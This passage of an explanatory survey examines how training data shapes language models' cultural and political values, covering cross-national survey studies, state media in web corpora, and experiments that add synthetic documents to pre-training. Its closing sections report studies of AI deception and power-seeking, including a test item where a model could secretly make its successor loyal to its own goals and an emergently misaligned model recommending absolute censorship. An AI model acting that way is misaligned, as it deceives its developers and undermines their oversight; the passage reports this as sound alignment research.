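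A larger study avoids the constants altogether. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten Chinese and ten American models on 19 moral questions from the World Values Survey and on a 36-item questionnaire about moral priorities. They compared the answers with those of individual people, including 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the World Values Survey. After removing each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, they calculated the cosine similarity between a person's ratings $a$ and a model's ratings $b$:

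$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

A similarity of 1 means that a model and a country's respondents have the same pattern of priorities, and 0 means that their patterns are unrelated. On the World Values Survey questions, the models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people, by 0.30 on average. This gap was only 0.03 smaller in the Chinese models. Like the American respondents, the models rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

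*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, on 200 prompts about individualism and power distance. In one prompt, an engineer named Meiling must choose between a personal project that could define her career and helping a team that is about to miss a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to protect most of her time for the project, while ERNIE Bot told her to help the team. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and ERNIE Bot scored −0.89, in line with the usual picture of the United States as more individualist than China.

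Negru and colleagues likewise concluded that models reflect the societies that built them. They compared GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They gave the first pair the statements in English and the second pair the statements in Chinese. On all six dimensions, the two pairs differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Cultural Gene* is the weakest evidence. The team asked each question only once, and their method description names the Chinese model only as an example ("e.g., Baidu's ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen"). They also omit the formula for their index of closeness to a country, so nobody can recompute it. Haslett and colleagues tested a later ERNIE model, and it too answered more like Americans.

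The debate study is more careful, but its main comparison used only the statements on which the American and Chinese pairs disagreed, which magnifies any difference between them. The team also published averages over all the relevant statements. On a scale from −2 to +2, these averages differ by at most 0.23 between the two countries' models on any dimension. The two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, differ from each other by more than that on every dimension. Negru and colleagues note that Qwen's scores fit China's, while DeepSeek's depart from them on several dimensions. With only two models per country, a result can depend heavily on which models the researchers picked.

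The wording of the questions also matters. Luther and Brown told each model that it was "an average person" and rephrased many questions to ask what the average person feels. The answers therefore show what kind of person a model treats as average, which may differ from what it would recommend. Several of the debate statements also concern Western politics, such as the American Electoral College or Brexit, and a Chinese model's answer about Brexit is weak evidence about Chinese attitudes to uncertainty.

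The studies also differed in what they compared. *The Cultural Gene* and the debate study mainly compared models from the two countries with each other, while Haslett and colleagues and Luther and Brown measured which country's people a model resembles. A Chinese model can give slightly more Chinese answers than an American model and still resemble Americans more than it resembles Chinese people. Haslett and colleagues' data fit this pattern, and their evidence is the best because they used the most models and compared them with individual people.

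These findings don't test whether China's rules on training text have worked, because those rules mostly target political content and the 19 survey questions are about personal and social conduct. Haslett and colleagues chose these questions partly because the survey lacks Chinese answers to some others, including those on political regimes.

### Changing the language or the stated nationality

A model does not have one fixed set of values, since its answers change with the language of the prompt and the nationality it is told to assume. These changes are usually too small to alter which country the model resembles. Haslett and colleagues found that on the World Values Survey, writing the prompt in the language of the people being compared raised similarity by about 0.04, as did assigning the model their nationality. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.30.

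Luther and Brown found larger shifts on Hofstede's questionnaire. Across the six models in their companion study, asking in Chinese instead of English reduced the total distance to China by 15%, while asking in English but telling the model it was Chinese reduced it by 30%. GPT-4.1 moved close to China when asked in Chinese, but both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States under every combination of language and nationality. In the debate study, most models' scores on most dimensions did not differ significantly between English and Chinese.

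Hofstede advised trusting differences between countries over absolute scores, and comparing differences is a fairer test of the nationality prompts. When Luther and Brown told DeepSeek-V3.1 that it was an average person from China instead of the United States, its individualism score fell by 62 points and its indulgence score by 45. The published differences between the countries are 71 and 44, so the model reproduced both well. But its achievement score rose by 59 points, against a published difference of 4, and its uncertainty avoidance score rose by 38, although China's is 16 points lower than America's. GPT-5 came closer to China's scores when told that it was an average Iranian (84 points away) than when told that it was Chinese (181 points away). When told that they were French, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France.

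These prompts test knowledge of other countries as much as values. A national model's default answers matter more, because most users do not state a nationality when they ask for advice. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compared the answers a system called JEV gave without a persona with those it gave as an American and as a Saudi. The default answers were closer to the American ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and question format. The exception was an Arabic version that asked about an unnamed third person, where the default answers fell midway between the American and Saudi ones.

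A model has a default set of values and a range of others that a prompt can bring out, and some models are more flexible than others. A one-line instruction costs almost nothing, so a government that pays for training should check how much better its model matches the country's values than an ordinary model given that instruction.

### How far to trust survey answers

Critics doubt that models' answers to questionnaires measure anything stable. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined studies that used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 political statements. Most of these studies forced models to pick one of the test's options. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when they were free not to choose, and that the answers could also change with the method used to force a choice or the wording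 of the question. The answers changed again when models responded in open-ended text, which is closer to what users see.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put numbers on the problem. They gave the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map to 12 models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

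Noise is the spread of a model's answers over ten repetitions plus the spread over 30 versions of the instructions. Signal is the spread between different models. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Larger models had this problem too, including GPT-4o, which failed on six of the ten questions. Switching the tone of the instructions between neutral, friendly and combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other.

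This is a serious objection to ranking models by their exact positions, but a weaker one to the finding that they share a Western lean. The ratio compares noise with the differences *between models*, so it would be high if all models gave nearly the same American answer. Nguyen and Ahmad found that every model they could place, including four Chinese ones, fell on the self-expression side of the map under neutral instructions. This result is coarse because it only locates the models in one half of the map, but it agrees with earlier work.

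*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends questionnaires on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean in the same political direction on many different ones, but concedes that forced choices miss much of what a model would write freely. Some systems' answers also vary less than others' when a prompt is repeated. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, JEV's most probable answer was the same in all 30 repetitions for 83 to 89% of prompts. Such consistency shows that a measurement is repeatable, but not that it predicts what the system will do elsewhere.

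Models' replies match a country's values least well on questions of advice and conduct. Negru and colleagues describe a benchmark by Kharchenko and colleagues in which models could tell opposing cultural values apart but applied them inconsistently when giving advice, even when a nationality was stated. In the experiment on wrapped presents and other everyday situations, models likewise recognized a country's norm more often than they recommended it. Newer tests try to measure free text directly. For example, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) ends each of ten personal dilemmas with "What should I do?" and compares the advice with survey data from the user's country. To evaluate what its model tells citizens, a national project should prefer tests like these and use a questionnaire mainly to decide which subjects to examine.

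### From a model's answers to its corpus

Researchers also disagree about the causes. Luther and Brown attribute the American lean to training data, and Fenech-Borg and colleagues give the same explanation for the differences they found. Negru and colleagues think post-training is the more likely source of the differences, partly because they doubt that anyone deliberately manipulates text on the scale of the web. China's standards for filtering corpora weaken that argument, but they do not show that filtering caused the differences.

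Haslett and colleagues consider possible causes in both pre-training and post-training. About half of the text on the web is in English, which could give models American values during pre-training. During post-training, developers train assistants to avoid harm, which could explain why models, like the American respondents, rate care for others so highly. Chinese companies may also have trained their models on answers from American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Such answers could be part of the training data at either stage.

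DeepSeek-V2 shows how hard it is to infer the effects of data curation from a finished model. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek filtered text reflecting specifically American views out of the model's training data, and that the model then did worse on tests of alignment with American views. Yet a small chat version of V2 was among the models that Haslett and colleagues found closer to Americans in their moral priorities. This survey result is compatible with several explanations: the filter may have missed the relevant text or had no bearing on these priorities, or post-training may have outweighed it.

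Questionnaires may also be better at detecting the effects of post-training than those of pre-training. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages to judge acts such as bribery and tax evasion. Answers varied more between languages than they did for ordinary personal dilemmas, but only when the question implied the problem without naming it. Powdthavee suggests that post-training teaches models one standard response to words like "bribe", and that differences learned from the text in each language appear when those words are absent. The evidence is tentative because the study's planned main test, a direct comparison of open and implied wording, was not statistically significant, and answers in Chinese did not fit the expected link with the quality of a country's institutions. If this explanation is right, survey questions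 that name the problem openly would miss part of a corpus's influence.

Refusals distort the comparison in the same direction. Five of the 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested would not answer some of the World Values Survey questions without a stated nationality, and Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their 12 models on the map. Models learn to refuse largely in post-training, so the surveys leave out some of the models that post-training most clearly changed.

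To separate the effects of pre-training and post-training, researchers would have to test the same model before and after post-training. A base model may not follow an instruction to reply with a number, but researchers can measure the probability it gives to each option. To learn how much the choice of pre-training text affected the base model's answers, they would also need a second base model that differs only in its corpus.

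## How the slant of training text reaches a model's answers

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model on a different corpus, because the developer keeps the data secret and retraining would be enormously expensive. Researchers have instead looked for slanted text in public corpora, trained small models on such text, and built models on text from a single period. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that language models reflect political biases in their training text and carry them into tasks such as detecting hate speech (cited in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026). *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on a state's influence, with six linked studies, five of them about China.

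### State-written news in training text

China's central government sends some newspapers scripted articles to print. Waight and colleagues gathered 530,694 articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both sets "state-coordinated media".

In their first study, they searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. They counted a web document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

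About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, while documents about football or the weather stayed near the overall rate. Most matches contained passages of state text rather than full reprints. Only 12% came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official websites would fail to remove most of this text.

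The second study looked for signs of the same text in commercial models, whose training data is secret. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

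The models had very probably trained on state-coordinated text, rather than just guessing the state phrases because official Chinese prose is formulaic. The ordinary phrases were easier to guess, since 44% of their openings had only one possible ending in the corpus, compared with about 6% for the state phrases. This test can't show how much state-coordinated text the models saw or whether it changed their opinions.

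### Adding scripted news to Llama 2

For the third study, Waight and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pre-training separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that followed a government script
- unscripted articles from the same pool of 46 newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
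- web documents from CulturaX, matched by length, with state-coordinated text taken out.

The team trained each version on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens and saved a copy after every 6,400. To save computing, they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They then gave every saved copy, and the original Llama 2, the same post-training on 6,706 mostly English examples. Any difference between the finished models should therefore come from the added documents.

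Each model answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o judged whether the retrained model's answer or the original's was more favourable to China. If the added text made no difference, each model's answer would be chosen about half the time.

After only 6,400 scripted examples, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Those examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, while Llama 2's original corpus had 2 trillion. All three sets of documents made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show the difference after all 64,000 examples:

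| Added text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Web documents | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted state news | No, a democratic country with a socialist form of democracy |

The comparison with unscripted news matters because scripted articles differ from web pages in many ways besides their politics. They have a newspaper's style and subjects, and people may write warmly about their own country without official prompting. The unscripted articles share most of these traits, so the remaining difference probably comes from the government's wording and emphasis. The match was imperfect because the topics were as broad as "local politics". The comparison also understates the government's total influence, because the government controls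 the unscripted news too.

The 80% figure is the share of questions on which the retrained model's answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a complete reversal. But GPT-4o also rated the answers from the model trained on scripted news as more favourable when it scored each answer on its own, and the main results held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

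In one follow-up test, the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese, and the effect of all three sets of documents shrank. Post-training in the language of the added text partly offset the slant, even though the examples were general requests and did not try to correct the model's politics.

Waight and colleagues present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely it resembles commercial training. If a model were trained from scratch, scripted news would be a small part of a large mixture. Llama 2 was trained on scripted news alone at the end, when text tends to have more influence, and its earlier training included little Chinese text to balance it. The experiment is a better guide for national projects that continue pre-training a foreign model, as TAIDE did in Taiwan, because they also add text late to a model that may handle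 their language poorly.

### Why the language of the added text matters

The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, and they had the strongest effect on answers to questions in simplified Chinese. The effect was next strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean. It was weaker in languages such as Russian and Spanish, though English answers also became somewhat more favourable.

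This order follows the number of tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. Training on a document adjusts the parameters that help predict its tokens. A question with many of the same tokens uses those parameters, while a Spanish question shares few tokens with a Chinese newspaper. One model can therefore give different political answers in different languages.

When countries share a language, text from one therefore influences the answers that citizens of the others get. This spillover was strongest in Taiwan's traditional characters, so news written for mainland readers could affect what a model tells Taiwanese users. Publishers have more influence when their language is spoken mainly in their own country, but citizens who ask questions in English would notice less of the effect.

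### From small models to commercial ones

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know the original language of each answer, chose the one that reflected better on its subject. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China, compared with 52.8% on other questions.

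When AI models judged the answers, the gap was larger in the larger models. The Chinese answer won 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. The team used models from 2024 but replicated the result with the newest models available when the paper was published. Greater size and ability evidently did not remove the effect.

The fifth study repeated the test with questions that people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. The team also found that about half of a sample of Chinese users' conversations about politics were requests to write something, such as a school essay. A slant in the model can therefore end up in text that users present as their own.

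None of this isolates state media as the cause. Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China for other reasons, and the web documents in the Llama 2 experiment also raised favourability. Developers may also do more post-training in English, which would leave Chinese answers closer to the pre-training text.

The team also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions about the country, in both languages. Chinese and American models differed little in the largest survey study, so Chinese models are evidently much more distinctive on politics than on personal morality. The comparison with GPT-4o can't show at which stage of training DeepSeek acquired its political answers.

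In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues extended the test to 37 countries other than China, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. They asked four models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in English and in the national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. For countries with a free press, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or slightly more critical.

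The result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Several, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, have little text online, and models may handle their languages less well. People in these countries may also avoid criticizing the government in public, which would slant the text even if the state wrote none of it. The team repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. They also asked about the United States and China in each national language, to check that the language did not make every government look better. These checks make a general quirk of translation a less likely explanation, but they can't separate the effect of propaganda from that of censorship or fear.

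### State media in less widely written languages

The share of a corpus that a state can supply depends on how much other text exists in the language. Li and colleagues measured this share in FineWeb, a widely used family of web corpora. They listed state media websites, extracted every page from them, and published the result in October 2026 as a dataset of 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Because "state media" includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, they also marked whether the state controls each outlet's editorial line.

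State media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur web text, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian, mostly from controlled outlets. They also supplied 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.8% of Māori web text, all from independent broadcasters. The share was only 0.2% for Chinese and 1.0% for Russian, because so much other text exists in those languages.

The Uyghur corpus had only 166,000 pages, about 30,000 of them from state media. A government, or anyone else with a modest budget, could publish that many in a year. At least 58.5% of the state media pages came from outlets labelled "controlled". Since 2025 that label has also covered the American government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, so these pages did not necessarily come from Chinese outlets.

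These shares probably understate state influence, because they count only pages on the outlets' own sites. In Waight and colleagues' search, 88% of the documents with state-coordinated text came from elsewhere on the web.

State media can also influence answers after training, when a chatbot searches for documents before it replies. Li and colleagues tested four models on 251 disputed territories and let them retrieve articles from the state media of the countries involved. A country's articles moved the answers towards its own claims, and articles in English, written for foreigners, had the largest effect. A government could therefore filter its pre-training corpus carefully and still have a model that repeats another state's claims when it searches the web.

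### Political slant across a whole corpus

Most slant in a corpus is the combined effect of many writers. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify the documents' political leaning. The four pre-training corpora had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers could examine post-training data only for Olmo 3. That data contained less political content but leaned further left, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in supervised fine-tuning and 4.5 in preference optimization.

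They also estimated where each corpus stood on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. With $S$ documents in support of a policy and $O$ opposed, the corpus's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

so a corpus with 70 supporting and 30 opposing documents scores 0.4. They measured the models' stances with 239 political statements, each asked in 72 versions and 30 times per version. Across the eight issues, the stances of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3's base model the correlation was already above 0.9, and supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 0.96. Ceron and colleagues infer that the model's political direction was already in place after pre-training.

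This evidence is weaker than the high correlations suggest. The four pre-training corpora also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model would match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Correlation also doesn't measure how strong a slant is. Post-training could double the strength of every stance without changing the correlation, and the fine-tuning data did have a stronger slant than the pre-training corpora on five of the eight issues. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that changing the data would change the model.

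Their comparison of corpora is more useful to a national project. The developers had filtered these corpora to very different degrees, mostly for quality, yet they all leaned the same way politically. This kind of filtering is therefore unlikely to change a model's values much, so a curator who wants a different slant would have to select for it.

### Models trained on text from another period

Models trained from scratch on text from before a chosen year come closest to showing how a corpus from one society affects a whole model. The largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Others cover national literatures. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918,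 and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of Classical Chinese.

Talkie's answers differ greatly from a current model's. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels. Those answers reflect its knowledge and are little evidence of its values.

*Time Machine Experiments*, by Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), provides indirect evidence about talkie's values. In the study, 240 people talked to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and then predicted whether it would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own. This belief weakened more in the talkie group, presumably because they found some of its judgements worse than they had expected. However, the experiment measured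 people's beliefs about the past, not the difference between the two models' values.

Yakura and colleagues explain that researchers don't just tell a current model to answer as if it were 1930 because knowledge from later years leaks into its answers. Luther and Brown's tests showed a similar weakness in instructions to assume a nationality. Unlike prompting, training only on text from before a cutoff date excludes the later text altogether.

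Even so, talkie's outlook comes partly from post-training. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, its makers fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, then used a language model as the judge in preference optimization. The fine-tuning text came from the same period as the corpus, but the judge may have introduced present-day preferences. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained their model on 54 billion tokens of older English and limited every answer in its post-training data to words from historical documents. Both teams evidently thought that ordinary modern post-training would spoil the effect of the corpus.

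Talkie's makers have also released a modern base model with the same architecture, trained with the same amount of computation. Asking both base models moral questions would avoid the problem of post-training and would be close to the test that the survey studies lacked. The two corpora would still differ in more than their dates, because talkie learned only from printed matter and a modern corpus normally includes a lot of casual writing.

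Yakura and colleagues warn that such a model does not show what people of the time believed. It learned from those who could publish and whose work libraries kept. A national model trained on a country's books and newspapers would likewise reflect the values of the country's writers and publishers, who may differ a good deal from its citizens as a whole.

### Why an unfiltered corpus is not neutral

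A developer who trains on whatever the web contains, to avoid choosing a nation's values, is still using text that states and publishers have influenced. Censors remove criticism before crawlers can collect it. State outlets usually publish without a paywall, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block crawlers.

Li and colleagues found that this imbalance has grown. Controlled outlets' share of state media pages in English web crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the sharpest rise, which began in late 2024, to publishers opting out of crawling, which cut the number of independent pages several-fold but hardly affected the controlled ones. Part of the increase comes from applying 2025 labels to every year, but with 2022 labels the share still rises from 33% to 82%. State media as a whole made up at most 0.6% of English pages, so the change affects the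 mix of news more than the whole corpus.

Governments also publish very unequal amounts. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian views using about 216,000 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets and about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. One Russian article says Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian one says Russia annexed it. If a model were trained on all these articles, its training data would contain the Russian version far more often, even if nobody chose that balance.

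This is a good argument against treating the raw web as neutral, and it supports TildeOpen's reasons for filtering Russian propaganda, but it is a weaker argument for any particular filter. The web's slants come from many sources that partly offset one another, at least in the larger languages, whereas a national curator applies one set of preferences to the whole corpus. Even a rule with no political purpose can change the balance, such as Apertus's exclusion of pages whose owners had opted out of collection. If independent publishers opt out more often than state-controlled ones, as Li and colleagues found, that rule will have raised the share of state-controlled news in the remaining data.

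## Adding text that shows the wanted values

A developer who dislikes a corpus's slant can add text that slants the other way. The best-controlled experiments on this are about how AI systems behave, such as whether they deceive people.

A base model has no single outlook. When a prompt says "You are an AI assistant", the model predicts what such a character would do, using only what it learned from its training text about AI assistants and similar characters. If that text is full of films and essays in which machines deceive their makers, the model is more likely to predict deception. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A base model's alignment prior is the mix of good and bad behaviour it shows in a given role. A developer can try to improve this prior by adding descriptions of well-behaved assistants to the training text.

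### Labels and rewritten pages

Earlier researchers worked mainly with text that was already in the corpus. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, pre-trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, a program $R$ scored every sentence by how unlikely it was to offend. The team put a label $c_i$ in front of each sentence $x_i$: "good" if $R(x_i)$ reached a threshold, and "bad" if it did not. Training then minimized

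$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(c_i, x_i \mid c_1, x_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, x_{i-1})$$

The model still learned from offensive sentences, but it learned to associate them with the label "bad". To get inoffensive text, the team prompted the model with the label "good". The resulting text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pre-training. When Korbak and colleagues introduced the labels only in fine-tuning, for up to 1.6 billion tokens, the models stayed considerably more toxic than the one pre-trained with labels.

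This is direct evidence for acting early, although it comes from very small models. The method also depends on a program that can score every sentence. Software recognizes insults fairly well, but it would have much more trouble recognizing sentences that fit Latvian or Indonesian values. Whoever built the program would also decide what those values are.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used both labels and new text to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and tagged harmful passages. They then had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain what was wrong with them, producing about 100 billion tokens. The team also turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, and those conversations into articles with a moral lesson. Attempts to get harmful output from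 the model succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. Scores on standard ability tests stayed about the same, though the model refused somewhat more harmless requests. Because they combined several methods, these figures do not show how much the new text contributed.

One of their examples shows how rewriting can remove historical details. The original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's past, connected with racism. The moral is clearer, but the opening of the new text leaves out the place, the year and the souvenir trade. Few people would dispute this moral, but a government that rewrote pages about its own wars in this way would choose both the moral and which facts to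 drop.

### The effect of one per cent

Tice and colleagues tested added text on a larger scale. They pre-trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first was a baseline trained on the ordinary corpus. For the second, they used a list of keywords to remove text about AI, which flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

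The test has 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals that the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Small models tend to choose whichever option comes first, so the team averaged the answers over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders.

Another AI model wrote the questions from articles and a textbook about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, including research papers, news reports, lectures and film plots. It generated none for the textbook questions. In many of the positive documents, the AI considers the misaligned action before rejecting it.

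The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The post-trained models had a system prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Version | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
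| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, and the effect extended to questions that had no matching documents. Doing both lowered the base model's rate on the article questions to 4%, but after post-training this model did only slightly better than the one trained with added examples alone (7% compared with 9%). A developer could therefore leave the existing corpus unchanged for this purpose.

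All four versions had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens and then preference optimization with DPO. Afterward, the baseline and the version with good examples still differed by 25 percentage points. But the safety examples in that post-training mostly taught models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. It would be fairer to compare the documents with post-training aimed at the same behaviour.

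Tice and colleagues also tested ordinary models of about the same size that had not been trained on their documents. One was Olmo 3, whose post-training the team had used as the basis for its own, leaving out the final stage of reinforcement learning. With the same system prompt, Olmo 2 chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, Olmo 3 13% and Llama 2 19%. A better ordinary model can therefore reach low rates without special documents, and the baseline of 34% was easy to improve on.

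### Adding the documents early or late

To find out when the documents work best, the team also trained versions with them only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage of continued pre-training at the end. That stage had 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

| Good examples added | Synthetic tokens | Misaligned choices, base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with system prompt | Average on seven ability tests |
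|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 34.9% | 33.5% | 49% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 45% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24.2% | 13.8% | 47% |
| At the end only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15.2% | 9.4% | 47% |

Adding documents only at the end of the base model's training worked nearly as well, after post-training, as adding them throughout, and it took one eleventh of the synthetic text. This counts against the view that values must be taught early if they are to last. It also helps national projects that start from someone else's base model, since the extra stage used less than 0.2% as many tokens as the rest of the base model's training. The team estimated that a full run costs about $35,000, and paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens of documents. Correcting a mistake in documents added at the end would therefore be cheap.

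The poor result for midtraining is harder to explain. That version was trained on as many synthetic tokens as the one with documents at the end, yet without a system prompt it made misaligned choices 24.2% of the time. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation and had the resources for only one run per version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The loss of ability is uncertain for the same reason. It averaged 2 to 4 percentage points, but for the version with documents throughout, scores fell from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and from 85% to 74% on an easy science exam. When the team added the same documents to the filtered corpus, both losses almost disappeared, but the mathematics score fell from 35% to 24%. This inconsistency suggests that part of the loss is ordinary variation between runs.

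### Results that do not fit the theory

The model trained with added examples of bad AI behaviour was the worst as a base model, but after post-training it made misaligned choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline, so models don't seem to simply copy the AIs they read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it, which also matters when deciding whether to filter a corpus at all. Timing mattered here too. When they added the bad examples only in midtraining or at the end, the post-trained models were worse than the baseline, at 42% and 43%.

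Good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly in general. The team fine-tuned all four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every version became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, a model that had been trained on the good examples and then fine-tuned on the financial advice recommended absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity.

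The effect was also narrow, as scores for general personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, hardly differed between the base models. Training on 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kind AI worked less well, with a rate of misaligned choices well above the rate with the targeted documents. Most of the text in the stories is plot and scenery, while the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions. Part of the fall to 9% may therefore come from practice on similar cases.

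Tomek Korbak, who led the 2023 study of labels, later led a test of the same documents on a larger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of the good examples, one on as many tokens of the bad examples, and one on neither. All three then went through post-training for reasoning, with no safety training.

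On the questions Tice and colleagues wrote, the copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. In tests of ordinary conversation, both copies with extra documents did at least as well as the one without, and which documents they had seen mostly made no difference. On tasks the models carried out as agents, all three did about equally well on average. The OpenAI team suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, which then learned good conduct more readily from reinforcement learning. If so, the subject of the added text mattered more than the behavior it showed, which would be a serious problem for anyone using added text to teach one side of a dispute.

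### Documents or example answers

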